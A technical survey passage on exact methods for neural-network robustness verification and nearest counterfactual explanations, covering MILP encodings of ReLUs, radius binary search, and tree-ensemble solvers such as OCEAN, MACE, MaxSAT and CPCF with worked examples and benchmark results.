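To speed up proofs, the search has to compute fewer bounds. Ren and colleagues' tool, BMiner, does so by skipping levels of the tree. Bounds usually improve with each split along a path, so BMiner uses the improvement so far to estimate how many splits a proof will need. It then makes all of those splits at once and computes a bound only for the result. If it has gone too far, it uses a binary search to find the earliest level at which the proof works. BMiner's average time on each network was 17% to 29% lower than α,β-CROWN's, but in the worst case it took about 17% longer.

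The order can affect proofs if the search carries information from one branch to another. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the subproblems created by ReLU splits as independent, and the argument about order relies on that independence. Reluplex and Planet learn which combinations of splits cannot lead to a counterexample, and BICCOS turns closed branches into cuts for the rest of the tree. An order that produces useful cuts early can reduce the remaining work.

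### Searching neuron states for missed counterexamples

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a search over combinations of neuron states for counterexamples that gradient-based attacks miss. Once every neuron's state is fixed, an LP solver can find the best input for that combination, but these complete combinations are at the bottom of the search tree. Verifiers usually split the subproblem with the worst bound first, which tends to produce a wide, shallow tree that rarely reaches the complete combinations.

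BaB-Attack moves deep into the search tree quickly. It expands several levels at once, keeps a limited random sample of the new subproblems, favouring those with the worst bounds, and repeats. A MILP solver searches the most promising subproblems, in which many neurons already have fixed states.

A second search runs at the same time and starts from near misses, inputs that almost change the decision. It keeps most of the neuron states of one near miss but lets the solver change those that differ between near misses.

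Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on six networks, using 3,200 images for which three strong attacks had found no counterexample and α,β-CROWN had found no proof. With a limit of one hour per image, a MILP solver alone found counterexamples for 56 images, and BaB-Attack found them for 88. On one MNIST network, BaB-Attack found 32 in an average of 167 seconds, while the solver alone found 20 in an average of 2,210 seconds. The best of six other attacks that search the input space found 7 across all the networks.

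More than 3,000 of the images remained undecided. BaB-Attack drops subproblems without ruling them out, so its failure to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. Adding backtracking would make the search complete in theory, but it would often take too long to finish.

Using bounds to guide the search order helped more on a smaller MNIST network than on a larger one. On the smaller network, a random search from the top of the tree found 8 counterexamples, and a search guided by bounds found 16. On the larger network, guidance raised the number from 4 to 6, and adding the search around near misses raised it to 31.

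## Computing the exact distance for a neural network

A verifier checks whether any input that changes the decision lies within a fixed radius. To find the decision distance, we can run the verifier at a series of radii, or write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and use a general solver to minimise the distance directly.

### Halving the radius

Suppose an attack has found an alternative at an L∞ distance of 0.4, so the decision distance is between 0 and 0.4. We run the verifier with a radius of 0.2. If it finds an alternative, the distance is at most 0.2, and if it proves that there is none, the distance is more than 0.2. Either result halves the interval, and we then run the verifier at the midpoint of the new interval.

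This works because the answer can change only once as the radius grows. Every input within 0.1 of x is also within 0.2 of it, so a proof that no input within 0.2 changes the decision also covers all smaller radii. Likewise, an input within 0.2 that changes the decision is also within every larger radius.

Eight queries shrink the interval from 0.4 to about 0.0016, and a ninth shrinks it to 0.0008, which is enough for a precision of 0.001. Each further decimal place takes three or four more queries. The search can need fewer queries if the verifier returns an alternative closer than the distance tested. For example, if the query at 0.2 returns an alternative at distance 0.13, the upper bound drops to 0.13 at once.

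A distance that takes only whole-number values can be computed without a tolerance. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier for the L0 distance, which counts the pixels that change. If no change to three pixels alters the decision but some change to four does, the distance is exactly 4. Verification gets harder as more pixels may change, because an MNIST image contains about 80 million sets of three pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. The share of test problems that FocusBranch verified fell from 99.8% at three pixels to 86.6% at five, with a limit of half an hour per problem on most networks.

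In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used a verifier in this way to prove that a defence called adversarial retraining increased the distortion an attacker needs by a factor of 4.2. Such proofs are useful because many defences fail without them: attackers broke more than half of those accepted at one major 2018 conference. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the method ran Reluplex at smaller and smaller radii until no counterexample remained, and kept the last one found. That counterexample may not be the nearest, but its distance exceeds the minimum by no more than the last reduction in radius. The method is also slow and doesn't scale to large networks, according to the review.

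### The hardest radii are close to the answer

Some of the nine questions take longer to answer than others. At a small radius, few neurons are unstable and a quick bound often completes the proof. At a large radius, an attack usually finds an alternative. Neither shortcut works just below the decision distance, and the search gets closer to that distance as it halves the interval. Zhang and colleagues used a similar search to choose the radii for Oliva's test problems, counting the subproblems at each step, presumably because radii far from the decision distance would have made the problems too easy.

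*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) used a MILP to compute exact L∞ distances for ReLU networks, then tested five verifiers at slightly smaller radii. The correct answer was therefore always that no input within the radius changes the decision. With ten minutes per problem, the best verifier got 27 of the 31 right, and three others, including α,β-CROWN, got 19 each.

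Some of the failures were wrong answers. At 0.999 times the exact distance, several verifiers reported counterexamples where there were none, mostly because of numerical tolerances. One wrong answer makes a binary search return the wrong distance, because the search never goes back to the half it has discarded. Suppose the true distance is 0.25 and the verifier wrongly reports a counterexample within 0.2. Every later answer will be "none", and the search will end just below 0.2. Running the network on the reported input would expose the mistake. A false proof that no counterexample exists is harder to catch. Troxell and colleagues also found a bug that produced false proofs in a popular verifier, which its developers have since fixed.

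If the verifier runs out of time at some radius, the search can't halve the interval there. It can still try radii on either side, but it ends with a wider interval around the unresolved radius.

### Writing the network as a MILP

The direct route needs a description of the network that a MILP solver can read. The weighted sums are already linear, and so is every stable neuron. Tjeng and colleagues describe each unstable ReLU, with input z between l and u and output y, by adding a switch variable a:

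- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u × a
- y ≤ z − l × (1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1

The conditions allow exactly the two states of the neuron, one for each value of a. If a is 0, the third condition forces y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. If a is 1, the fourth condition forces y to equal z, and the first requires z to be at least 0.

If we let a take any value from 0 to 1, we get the triangle relaxation. So a MILP solver that starts by ignoring the whole-number requirement computes the same bound as the LP-based verifiers described earlier, and when it branches on a switch, it splits a neuron.

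Encoding the distance adds no switches. For L∞, the solver minimises one extra variable t that must be at least as large as every feature's change in either direction. For L1, each feature gets its own variable that must be at least as large as that feature's change, and the solver minimises their sum. The squared L2 distance is quadratic, so it needs a solver that accepts quadratic objectives.

One more constraint encodes the change of decision. Troxell and colleagues solve a separate MILP for each other class, requiring that class to score at least as high as the original class, and take the smallest of the resulting distances. The constraint allows ties, so the solver may return a point on the decision boundary.

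We can follow the search on the small network from the earlier sections:

h(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), with x from −1 to 1.

Suppose the decision changes when h reaches 0.3, and the given input is −0.8. On the way up the tent, h equals x + 0.5, so the nearest alternative is −0.2, at distance 0.6. A plain branch-and-bound search on the MILP finds it in five subproblems:

1. With all three switches free, the triangles allow h to be as high as x + 1 when x is negative. This reaches 0.3 at x = −0.7, so the lower bound on the distance is 0.1.
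2. Making the first neuron inactive requires x ≤ −0.5. The relaxed h is then at most 0.125, so the search prunes this case.
3. Making it active allows h to be at most 1.25x + 0.75 when x is negative. This reaches 0.3 at x = −0.36, and the lower bound rises to 0.44.
4. Making the third neuron inactive as well lowers the limit to x + 0.5, which reaches 0.3 at x = −0.2. The real network also outputs 0.3 there, so −0.2 becomes the incumbent.
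5. Making the third neuron active instead requires x ≥ 0.5, which is at least 1.3 away. The search prunes this case and stops.

### Getting the limits right first

The initial lower bound of 0.1 was poor because the limits l and u allowed for every x from −1 to 1. If an attack has found the alternative −0.1, at distance 0.7, the search only needs to cover inputs from −1 to −0.1. The second and third neurons are inactive throughout that range, so they need no switches. The first neuron's upper limit falls from 1.5 to 0.4. The initial lower bound rises to 0.475, and one split completes the search.

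In a real network, tight limits take time to compute, so Tjeng and colleagues use progressive bound tightening. Their tool, MIPVerify, first calculates each neuron's limits by interval arithmetic. It solves linear programs for tighter limits only when the first limits do not prove the neuron stable, since tighter limits would not improve the description of a stable neuron. In the first layer, interval arithmetic already gives the best possible limits, because the pixels vary independently.

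Tjeng and colleagues removed one optimisation at a time to measure its effect. The task was to decide, for each MNIST test image, whether a network with 4,804 ReLUs had a counterexample within an L∞ radius of 0.1. A node is a subproblem in the solver's search tree.

| Version | Mean time per image | Mean nodes | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.5 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| Linear programs for limits without trying intervals first | 7.8 s | 1.91 | 0% |
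| Limits computed for the whole input space | 58 s | 649.63 | 0.5% |
| Limits widened to −M and M, with M the larger of −l and u | 4,598 s | 1,279.06 | 3% |

Progressive tightening halved the time but did not change the search tree. Ignoring the restricted input domain hurt performance far more than omitting progressive tightening. Each pixel could move by only 0.1, but this version calculated the limits as if every pixel could take any value from 0 to 1. The mean number of nodes rose from 1.91 to about 650. The 58 seconds for this version do not include an hour spent computing the limits once for all images.

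### What the exact solver made possible

Reluplex was the main complete verifier when Tjeng and colleagues did their work, between 2017 and 2019. Their verifier, MIPVerify, was two to three orders of magnitude faster at finding the smallest L∞ change that produces a chosen wrong label, although the Reluplex times came from another paper. Even on these networks, which had only two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons, the best lower bound from methods that don't branch was less than half the exact distance. If a network were robust to changes of up to 0.1, such a method would certify it only up to about 0.05.

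Their best-known result is for a fixed radius of 0.1. For the network in the table, exactly 4.38% of the MNIST test images had a counterexample within that radius, including the 1.89% that the network misclassified without any change. Earlier methods could only place the figure between a lower bound of 4.11%, from a standard gradient attack called PGD, and an upper bound of 5.82%, from the best earlier proofs. The full test set took about ten hours on eight processors, and the solver needed no branching for more than 95% of the images.

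A second network with the same architecture but different training took 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 for the first. It had an average of 546 unstable neurons, compared with 121. The solver ran out of time on some images, so the error rate is known only to be between 4.21% and 7.21%. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes MIPVerify's complexity as exponential in the number of unstable neurons.

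A better MILP formulation of the same network can also reduce solving time. *FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite MILPs and kept the versions that the solver Gurobi finished fastest. For finding the smallest L1 change, the average time fell from 69.5 seconds with Tjeng and colleagues' formulation to 21.4 seconds, and the number of problems solved within ten minutes rose from 71 to 86 out of 100. FormuEvo accepts a rewritten version if its answers match the known optimal distances on a set of smaller problems. This is good evidence that the two formulations are equivalent, but not proof, so anyone who wants a guarantee would still have to check the new constraints.

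### Counterfactuals for loan and recidivism data

Networks that score people tend to have far fewer inputs than image classifiers. Mohammadi and colleagues computed nearest counterfactuals for networks trained on the standard datasets Adult (census records, 51 inputs), Credit (20 inputs) and COMPAS (criminal records used to predict reoffending, 7 inputs). An earlier exact method, MACE, searched over radii using a solver for logical formulas, which might never finish even for a network with 20 neurons.

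They tried both routes to the exact distance. Their radius search starts from a very small radius and doubles it until it finds a counterfactual, then repeatedly halves the last interval. With distances scaled to run from 0 to 1 and a precision of 0.001, a counterfactual at distance 0.003 takes four questions and one at 0.3 takes 18, whereas ordinary halving from 1 takes ten in both cases. But doubling never tests a radius more than about twice the decision distance, so the limits on the neurons stay tight and each question is easier. Direct minimisation has to use limits for the whole input space, which hurt MIPVerify in the third row of the table.

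On networks with two layers of 10 neurons, both routes found distances similar to MACE's and were much faster. They also handled the L2 distance on Adult and Credit, where MACE produced nothing. Direct minimisation found nearer counterfactuals than DiCE, a gradient-based tool, and took less time. DiCE failed to find any counterfactual for 2 of the 500 people in the Adult test. As the networks grew, DiCE's running time rose more slowly than that of the exact methods on Adult and Credit, but its counterfactuals were still farther away.

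In theory, an exact method finds a counterfactual for everyone who has one, but a solver that rounds numbers can fail to do so. As the COMPAS networks got deeper, direct minimisation returned a valid counterfactual in 99.1% of cases and the radius search in 93.7%, which is below DiCE's 96.4%. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the failures to numerical instability in the solver, which can also inflate the distances. They suggest running both exact methods and comparing the results.

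### Whether the exact distance is worth the cost

The exact distance may not be worth computing if a quick attack gets within a few percent of it. The best evidence that attacks get this close comes from Marro and Lombardi, whose pool of seven attacks overestimated the distance by less than 5% on average. They used about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and nine networks per dataset. They computed the exact distances with MIPVerify, and the whole experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, or 39 days on one 48-core machine in their cluster. A faster version of the attacks ran in about eight hours on a desktop computer and was roughly as accurate.

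The errors were also consistent. A straight-line fit from the attack's distance to the exact one explained more than 99% of the variation, so a user could correct for most of the overestimate. That is probably good enough for comparing the average robustness of two such networks.

It is less clear that large networks would give similar results. The networks in the experiment had only 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and those trained in the ordinary way classified only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even at this size, the solver failed to prove an optimum for 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 ones. Marro and Lombardi left these examples out, so their averages don't show how well attacks do on them. Attacks may well do worst on these examples, since a network that is complicated around an input is hard for both the solver and the attacks.

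Input size alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since the attacks did slightly better on CIFAR-10 than on the smaller MNIST images. Training may matter more. Tjeng and colleagues tested a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.4. PGD found counterexamples within that radius for 39.22% of the images, but they existed for 48.98%. PGD failed most often when the decision distance was just below the radius. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that many of its decision distances fall just short of the tested radius, which would make it look robust under attack when it isn't.

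This does not necessarily conflict with the small errors Marro and Lombardi found, because PGD is one attack and they took the best result from seven. A small error in distance can also cause a large error in the number of images counted as robust. If the decision distance is 0.39 and an attack overestimates it by 4%, the estimate is 0.406, and the image wrongly counts as robust at 0.4.

For a large network, we could bound the overestimate with a certified lower bound on the distance. But if that bound is half the attack's distance, the attack's distance could be anywhere from exact to twice the true distance. The correction from the straight-line fit doesn't help here because it was fitted to networks whose exact distances were known. For the small networks in Mohammadi and colleagues' main tests, computing the exact distance was also faster than approximating it.

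### Closing the gap from both sides

In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) look for a compromise between attacks and exact solvers. For a fixed radius, their tool computes lower and upper bounds on the worst-case margin, which is the smallest value of the original decision's score minus a rival's score. If this margin is positive, the rival never wins within the radius. β-CROWN supplies the lower bound and splits neurons to raise it. The search stops when the two bounds are within a chosen tolerance, or earlier if the lower bound is positive or the upper bound is negative.

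E-Globe computes the upper bound by writing the ReLU differently. It writes a neuron's input as z = p − q, where p and q are at least 0 and their product is 0. One of them must then be 0, so p equals max(z, 0), the neuron's output. This formulation has no switches to branch on. The condition on the product makes the problem nonlinear, so the solver may stop at a local optimum, but any solution still corresponds to a real input. The margin of that input is therefore a valid upper bound, and if it is negative, the input is a counterexample.

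These upper bounds were close to the exact margin. On ten MNIST images with a radius of 0.1, they were 0.43 too high on average, while the lower bounds from α-CROWN without branching were 35.5 too low. Each bound took about 1.4 seconds, compared with 161 seconds for a MILP solver. On 100 CIFAR-10 images with a radius of 0.03, the average error was 0.003, compared with 0.204 for PGD.

The comparison of times makes E-Globe look better than it is, because the MILP solver also proves that its answer is optimal, while an upper bound alone proves nothing about robustness. Li and colleagues show the complete search on one difficult image, which took the MILP solver more than 2,000 seconds. On that image, E-Globe's advantage grew quickly as they loosened the tolerance. They report speedups of two to three orders of magnitude, depending on the tolerance, and classify E-Globe as incomplete.

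E-Globe can answer the questions in a binary search over the radius, except when its final interval for the margin includes zero. This is most likely near the decision distance, where the worst-case margin is close to zero. A narrow interval for the margin also doesn't guarantee a narrow interval for the distance. Suppose E-Globe proves that the worst-case margin at radius 0.2 is between −0.005 and 0.005. The decision distance must be very close to 0.2 if the margin falls steeply as the radius grows, but it could be well above or below 0.2 if the margin is nearly flat.

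## Discrete features and ensembles of decision trees

A decision tree's score changes only in jumps, unlike a ReLU network's score, which changes gradually with its inputs. At each split, the tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the input left or right, until the input reaches a leaf with a fixed score. A tree ensemble adds up the scores of many trees. The two main kinds are random forests, whose trees are trained independently on random samples of the data, and boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost is a popular program for building boosted trees.

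A tree ensemble's decision can change only when a feature crosses a split threshold, so the search only has to consider which thresholds to cross. This makes the problem discrete even if every feature is continuous.

### Two trees and nine combinations

Suppose a lender's model has two trees that use income and savings, both in thousands of pounds:

- **Tree 1:** If income is above 40, the score is +1. Otherwise, it is +1 if savings are above 18 and −2 if they are not.
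- **Tree 2:** If savings are above 6, the score is +1. Otherwise, it is +1 if income is above 50 and −2 if it is not.

The model approves an applicant if the total is above 0. Our applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 4, and we measure distance in L1.

The trees compare income only with 40 and 50, so both trees treat incomes of 41 and 49 the same. Income therefore has three intervals, and savings also has three, with thresholds at 6 and 18. The table gives the total score for each of the nine combinations and the distance to each one that leads to approval.

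| | Savings up to 6 | Savings from 6 to 18 | Savings above 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up to 40 | −4 | −1 | 2, at distance 14 |
| Income from 40 to 50 | −1 | 2, at distance 12 | 2, at distance 24 |
| Income above 50 | 2, at distance 20 | 2, at distance 22 | 2, at distance 34 |

The decision is constant within each combination, so the search only has to find the point in it nearest to the applicant. The nearest point that changes the decision has an income just above 40 and savings just above 6, at a distance of 12. Either change alone would leave the total at −1. Unlike a search along a curved boundary, this one can finish without a tolerance, apart from the tiny step needed to cross a threshold.

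We can list every combination of intervals when there are two features, but ten features with 20 thresholds each give 21¹⁰ combinations, or about 17 trillion. An exact method has to rule out most of them in large groups. One way is to add up the highest leaf score that each tree can still reach within a group. If income is at most 40 and savings are at most 18, tree 1 gives −2 and tree 2 gives at most +1, so the total is at most −1 and no input in that box gets approval. This bound can be loose, because one tree's highest leaf may require an income below 40 and another's an income above 50.

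Some features are discrete from the start. If a threshold on the number of open loans is 2.5, an applicant with two loans needs a third to cross it, so the distance is 1 instead of 0.5. The usual encoding of a categorical feature, such as type of employment, has one yes-or-no variable per category and requires exactly one "yes".

A search that ignores valid feature types and ranges, then rounds its answer afterwards, can fail badly. In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) tested the heuristic Feature Tweaking, which never returned an input with valid feature types and ranges. They then added a step that moved its candidates to valid values. Even with this step, the heuristic found no valid counterfactual for any of 500 people when applied to a random forest trained on the Adult census data.

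### Searching one feature at a time

*An exact counterfactual-example-based approach to tree-ensemble models interpretability* (Blanchart, 2021) applies branch-and-bound directly to the regions where an ensemble's score is constant. Each tree leaf is a box, and these regions are where the boxes overlap. The method builds each region one feature at a time, keeping only the leaves still reachable.

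In the example, the search splits on income first, which gives three intervals at distances 0, 10 and 20. For incomes up to 40, both savings thresholds still matter. For higher incomes, tree 1 has reached a leaf, so only tree 2's threshold at 6 remains. The complete search tree therefore has seven regions instead of nine.

The distance over the features chosen so far is a lower bound on the total distance, since later features can only add to it. The method first gets an incumbent from a quick depth-first pass starting at the applicant's own intervals. This pass finds the approval with savings above 18, at distance 14. The main search can then discard all incomes above 50, because they are at least 20 away. Among incomes from 40 to 50, it finds the approval at distance 12.

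Blanchart's search also discards a region if none of the remaining leaves favours the desired decision. With hundreds of trees, this test probably discards few regions until late in the search, because one favourable leaf is enough to keep a region. Adding up each tree's best remaining score would be a stronger test.

With N leaves and D features, the method creates at most (2N − 1)^D regions. Blanchart argues that it creates far fewer in practice, because distances grow and fewer leaves remain as the search adds features. Keeping the number low depends on finding a close incumbent early.

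Blanchart also compared the exact answers with those of FOCUS, a method that replaces the jumps in the trees with smooth curves so that it can use gradient descent. The test used handwritten digits described by 50 numerical features and a model with 200 trees. For images where the model had confused 5 and 6, the exact method changed about 3 features on average, with an average L2 distance of 0.20. FOCUS changed about 16, with an average distance of 0.37.

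### OCEAN's mixed-integer model

OCEAN, the method of Parmentier and Vidal, describes the ensemble as a MILP and leaves the search to a general solver. Its model has four parts:

- **Path variables.** For each level of each tree, a variable is 1 if the input goes left and 0 if it goes right. Each node also has a flow between 0 and 1. The root's flow is 1, and every split divides its flow between its two children in line with the left-or-right variable.
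- **Feature consistency.** Further constraints link the flows to the feature values, so that income can't be below 40 in one tree and above 50 in another.
- **Class scores.** The model multiplies each leaf's flow by its score and adds up the results. The desired decision must have a higher total than every other decision.
- **Distance.** The solver minimises the cost of the thresholds that the input crosses.

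To define the paths, only the left-or-right variables have to be restricted to whole numbers. Parmentier and Vidal prove that the flows then equal 0 or 1. A tree with five levels of splits has up to 32 leaves but needs only five of these variables, so 100 such trees need 500.

The linear relaxation allows fractional variables, so the applicant can go partly left and partly right. In the example, the relaxation sends one third of the applicant to the side of tree 1 with income above 40, which makes tree 1's score ⅔ × (−2) + ⅓ × 1 = −1. Raising the applicant's savings above 6 makes tree 2's score +1. The total is then 0, so a tiny further shift is enough for approval. The relaxation counts only a third of the income change, which gives a lower bound of 10/3 + 2, or about 5.33.

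Splitting on the left-or-right variables removes these partial paths. A plain branch-and-bound search needs seven subproblems:

| Subproblem | Lower bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 5.33 | Split tree 1 at income 40 |
| Income up to 40 | 6 | Split tree 1 at savings 18 |
| Income up to 40, savings up to 18 | None | Prune: no approvals |
| Income up to 40, savings above 18 | 14 | New incumbent at distance 14 |
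| Income above 40 | 10.67 | Split tree 2 at savings 6 |
| Income above 40, savings above 6 | 12 | New incumbent at distance 12 |
| Income above 40, savings up to 6 | 13.33 | Prune: farther than the incumbent |

An earlier MILP model, OAE, used a binary variable for every leaf and every interval. Parmentier and Vidal prove that OCEAN's relaxation is at least as tight as OAE's. OCEAN's constraints are also much sparser, with 18,330 non-zero coefficients for a forest of 100 trees trained on the Adult data, compared with 163,605 for OAE.

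On eight datasets, with 20 queries each, OCEAN took 0.5 to 3.0 seconds on average. OAE exceeded the 900-second limit on two of the datasets. Feature Tweaking was no faster than OCEAN on most of the eight, and its counterfactuals were 1.4 to 31.7 times as far from the query as the optimum.

### Turning the ensemble into a logical formula

MACE, the method of Karimi and colleagues, runs a binary search over the distance limit. For each limit, it writes every path through a tree as a logical condition, such as "income is at most 40, savings are above 18 and the score is +1". It also requires the decision to change and the distance to be within the limit. A satisfiability solver then looks for an input that meets all these conditions.

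The tolerance of the binary search can greatly affect how close the counterfactuals are. On the Credit data, with distances scaled from 0 to 1, Karimi and colleagues compared MACE's L1 counterfactuals for a random forest with the nearest training example that had a different decision. MACE's were 61% closer on average with a tolerance of 0.001, and 97% closer with a tolerance of 0.00001. Many of the true distances must have been so small that an error of 0.001 was large in comparison. The tighter tolerance increased the average time on this test from 41 to 90 seconds.

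Maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) can minimise the distance directly. It distinguishes hard conditions, which the answer must meet, from soft ones, which it may break at a price. Raevskaya and Lehtonen introduced a MaxSAT method for random forests in 2025. The hard conditions describe the trees and the desired decision, and the soft ones favour staying on the applicant's side of each threshold. For the example, the soft conditions and their prices are:

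- income at most 40: 10
- income at most 50: 10
- savings at most 6: 2
- savings at most 18: 12

An income above 50 breaks the first two conditions and gives a distance of 20, which is correct. The nearest alternative breaks the first and third, for a total of 12.

Raevskaya and Lehtonen's encoding requires hard voting, in which each tree casts one vote and the majority wins. Soft voting averages the probabilities the trees assign to each decision, and can give a different result. If three trees give approval a probability of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, hard voting approves the applicant by two votes to one, but soft voting rejects her because the average is 0.40. The search therefore has to use the same rule as the model it explains, and ocean-py's documentation page *Weighted MaxSAT Backend* describes a setting for this.

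Counting votes in a logical formula takes far fewer conditions than adding up decimal scores. Categories also suit such formulas because they are already yes-or-no variables. *Optimal counterfactual explanations for random forests with MaxSAT*, a thesis from Aalto University, reports that its MaxSAT algorithm outperformed existing approaches in most cases and did best on datasets with mainly categorical features.

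### Propagation and learning from conflicts

Constraint programming gives each variable a list of possible values and removes those that the constraints rule out. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a method called CPCF. CPCF represents each numerical feature as a whole number, the index of the interval containing the feature's value. Income in the example is 0, 1 or 2, and a lookup table gives the amount each value adds to the distance from the original input. CPCF also has a yes-or-no variable for each leaf and requires exactly one "yes" per tree.

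Removing one value often makes others impossible, and repeating this step is called propagation. Suppose the solver has found the approval at distance 14 and now requires a smaller distance:

1. Income above 50 would cost 20 and savings above 18 would cost 14, so the solver removes both.
2. Each tree now has two reachable leaves, with scores of −2 and +1.
3. If either tree gives −2, the total is at most −1. Both trees must therefore give +1.
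4. Tree 1 now requires income above 40, and tree 2 requires savings above 6. This is the alternative at distance 12.

If the solver then requires a distance below 12, the same steps lead to a contradiction, which proves that 12 is optimal. The solver does not have to split in either round.

In larger ensembles, propagation usually stops before it settles every variable. The solver then guesses a value and continues until it finds a solution or a contradiction. Modern satisfiability solvers also use conflict learning, which identifies the guesses that caused a contradiction and adds a condition that rules out that combination.

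Suppose the model has a third tree that adds +0.5 or −0.5 depending on age. The solver guesses an age group, then an income up to 40, then savings up to 18. The total is now at most −2 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so approval is impossible. Age doesn't affect this result, because even the better age score isn't enough. The solver learns that income must be above 40 or savings above 18. This rule applies to every age group, whereas a search without learning could reach the same contradiction in each one. BICCOS, described earlier, shortens its cuts for neural networks for the same reason.

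Blanchart's method and OCEAN use branch-and-bound in the strict sense, because they compute a lower bound on the distance for each part of the search and compare it with the best distance found so far. MACE, MaxSAT and CPCF rely mainly on propagation and conflict learning. They also split the problem by guessing values, but they usually discard a part because its conditions, which include the distance limit, contradict each other. The distinction isn't strict, since CPCF's solver, CP-SAT, can also use linear relaxations, and MILP solvers also propagate constraints.

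### How the exact methods compare

Khouna and colleagues tested CPCF, OCEAN, MACE and MaxSAT on ten datasets and three types of ensemble: random forests with hard voting, random forests with soft voting, and XGBoost. They extended the MaxSAT encoding to soft voting, and left MACE out of the XGBoost tests because it doesn't support XGBoost. The standard ensemble had 100 trees with up to five levels of splits. They ran 250 queries for each dataset and ensemble type, and gave each method 900 seconds per query.

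On hard-voting forests, MaxSAT solved the largest share of queries in the shortest time. It lost this advantage with soft voting because the formulas became much larger. CPCF was the fastest method on soft-voting forests and XGBoost. Its median time on soft-voting forests ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across datasets, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. Both proved the optimum for more than 99% of the queries. MACE was rarely competitive. It came first in only one of 3,380 rankings, which covered 1,690 test configurations ranked once by total time and once by solver time.

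CPCF is faster than OCEAN largely because it takes less time to set up the problem. The times include creating all the variables and constraints, and without this step the two methods took about the same time on soft-voting ensembles. Earlier studies usually reported solver time alone, which partly explains why OCEAN looked faster in 2021. Khouna and colleagues also gave OCEAN stricter numerical tolerances than the original version used. A user who runs many queries on the same model can build the MILP once and reuse it, which makes OCEAN more competitive.

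Under L2 distance, OCEAN's problem becomes quadratic, while for CPCF a new distance mostly just changes the numbers in the lookup tables. CPCF's lead grew under L2 on datasets with many numerical features.

CPCF also found good answers sooner than OCEAN during the search, which helps if time runs out. MACE and MaxSAT did not provide intermediate answers in these tests.

### Limits on what can change

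Actionability constraints are limits on what a person can change. If the applicant in the example can't raise her income, the nearest input that would be approved is at distance 14, with savings above 18.

Besides fixing features, Parmentier and Vidal's model can require that a change in one feature come with a change in another, and can limit the total time or money the changes take. Fixing features can also make the search easier. Blanchart's method first removes every leaf that conflicts with the fixed values, then searches only over the remaining features.

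These constraints can greatly increase the distance. Karimi and colleagues computed nearest counterfactuals for 500 people from the Adult data, using a random forest. Under L1, 20.4% of the counterfactuals changed the person's age. When the search had to keep age fixed, the distance for these people doubled on average. For 7.4% of the 500, the original counterfactual required them to become younger. Ruling out only reductions in age increased the distance for this group by 61% on average. Karimi and colleagues take the results as a sign that the forest's predictions depend strongly on age.

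Another constraint can exclude answers that the search has already found, so that the applicant gets a choice. In one example, a logistic regression model predicted that a borrower with a latest bill of $370 and a latest payment of $40 would default. The nearest counterfactual kept the bill almost the same and raised the payment to $1,448. The next had no bill and a payment of $1,241. The same constraint works for tree ensembles.

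### Alternatives that resemble real data

An input can satisfy all of these constraints and still be unlike any real person. Parmentier and Vidal point out that random forests make arbitrary decisions in regions with little training data. If such a region is close to the applicant, an exact search will return an alternative from it.

To prevent this, they add a plausibility constraint based on an isolation forest, a set of trees that detects outliers. Each tree splits the training data at random until the examples are separated. An unusual example tends to be separated after far fewer splits than a typical one, so the constraint requires the alternative's average path through the trees to be long enough. The isolation forest learns only from examples with the desired decision, so the constraint checks whether the alternative is typical of people who got that decision.

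An isolation forest is a tree ensemble, so OCEAN and CPCF can describe it with the same kinds of variables as the classifier. Including it makes the problem larger, because it adds trees and thresholds. The table gives Khouna and colleagues' results for soft-voting forests. The second column shows how many of CPCF's nearest alternatives were plausible when the search did not require plausibility. The other columns give median times without and with the plausibility constraint, which guarantees that every alternative is plausible.

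| Dataset | Plausible without constraint | CPCF, without → with | OCEAN, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 96% | 4.6 → 10.9 s | 10.3 → 27.0 s |
| Breast Cancer | 22% | 1.9 → 16.5 s | 7.2 → 38.0 s |
| COMPAS | 82% | 2.0 → 17.8 s | 12.0 → 48.4 s |
| Credit Card | 70% | 3.1 → 12.9 s | 15.7 → 39.9 s |
| German Credit | 68% | 3.4 → 12.2 s | 13.9 → 50.7 s |
| Online News | 82% | 6.3 → 21.6 s | 41.9 → 132.5 s |
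| Phishing | 80% | 2.1 → 9.3 s | 6.8 → 28.0 s |
| Seeds | 18% | 1.6 → 18.5 s | 20.2 → 78.5 s |
| Spambase | 50% | 11.6 → 43.4 s | 61.9 → 106.7 s |
| Students | 90% | 1.4 → 9.5 s | 5.8 → 25.8 s |

The constraint added 6 to 32 seconds to CPCF's median time, making it 2.4 to 11 times as long. CPCF was still faster than OCEAN on every dataset.

The share of nearest alternatives that were plausible differed slightly between OCEAN and CPCF on some datasets. On Breast Cancer, for example, it was 26% for OCEAN and 22% for CPCF. Both methods find the minimum distance, so the shares probably differed because several inputs tied for nearest and the solvers chose different ones.

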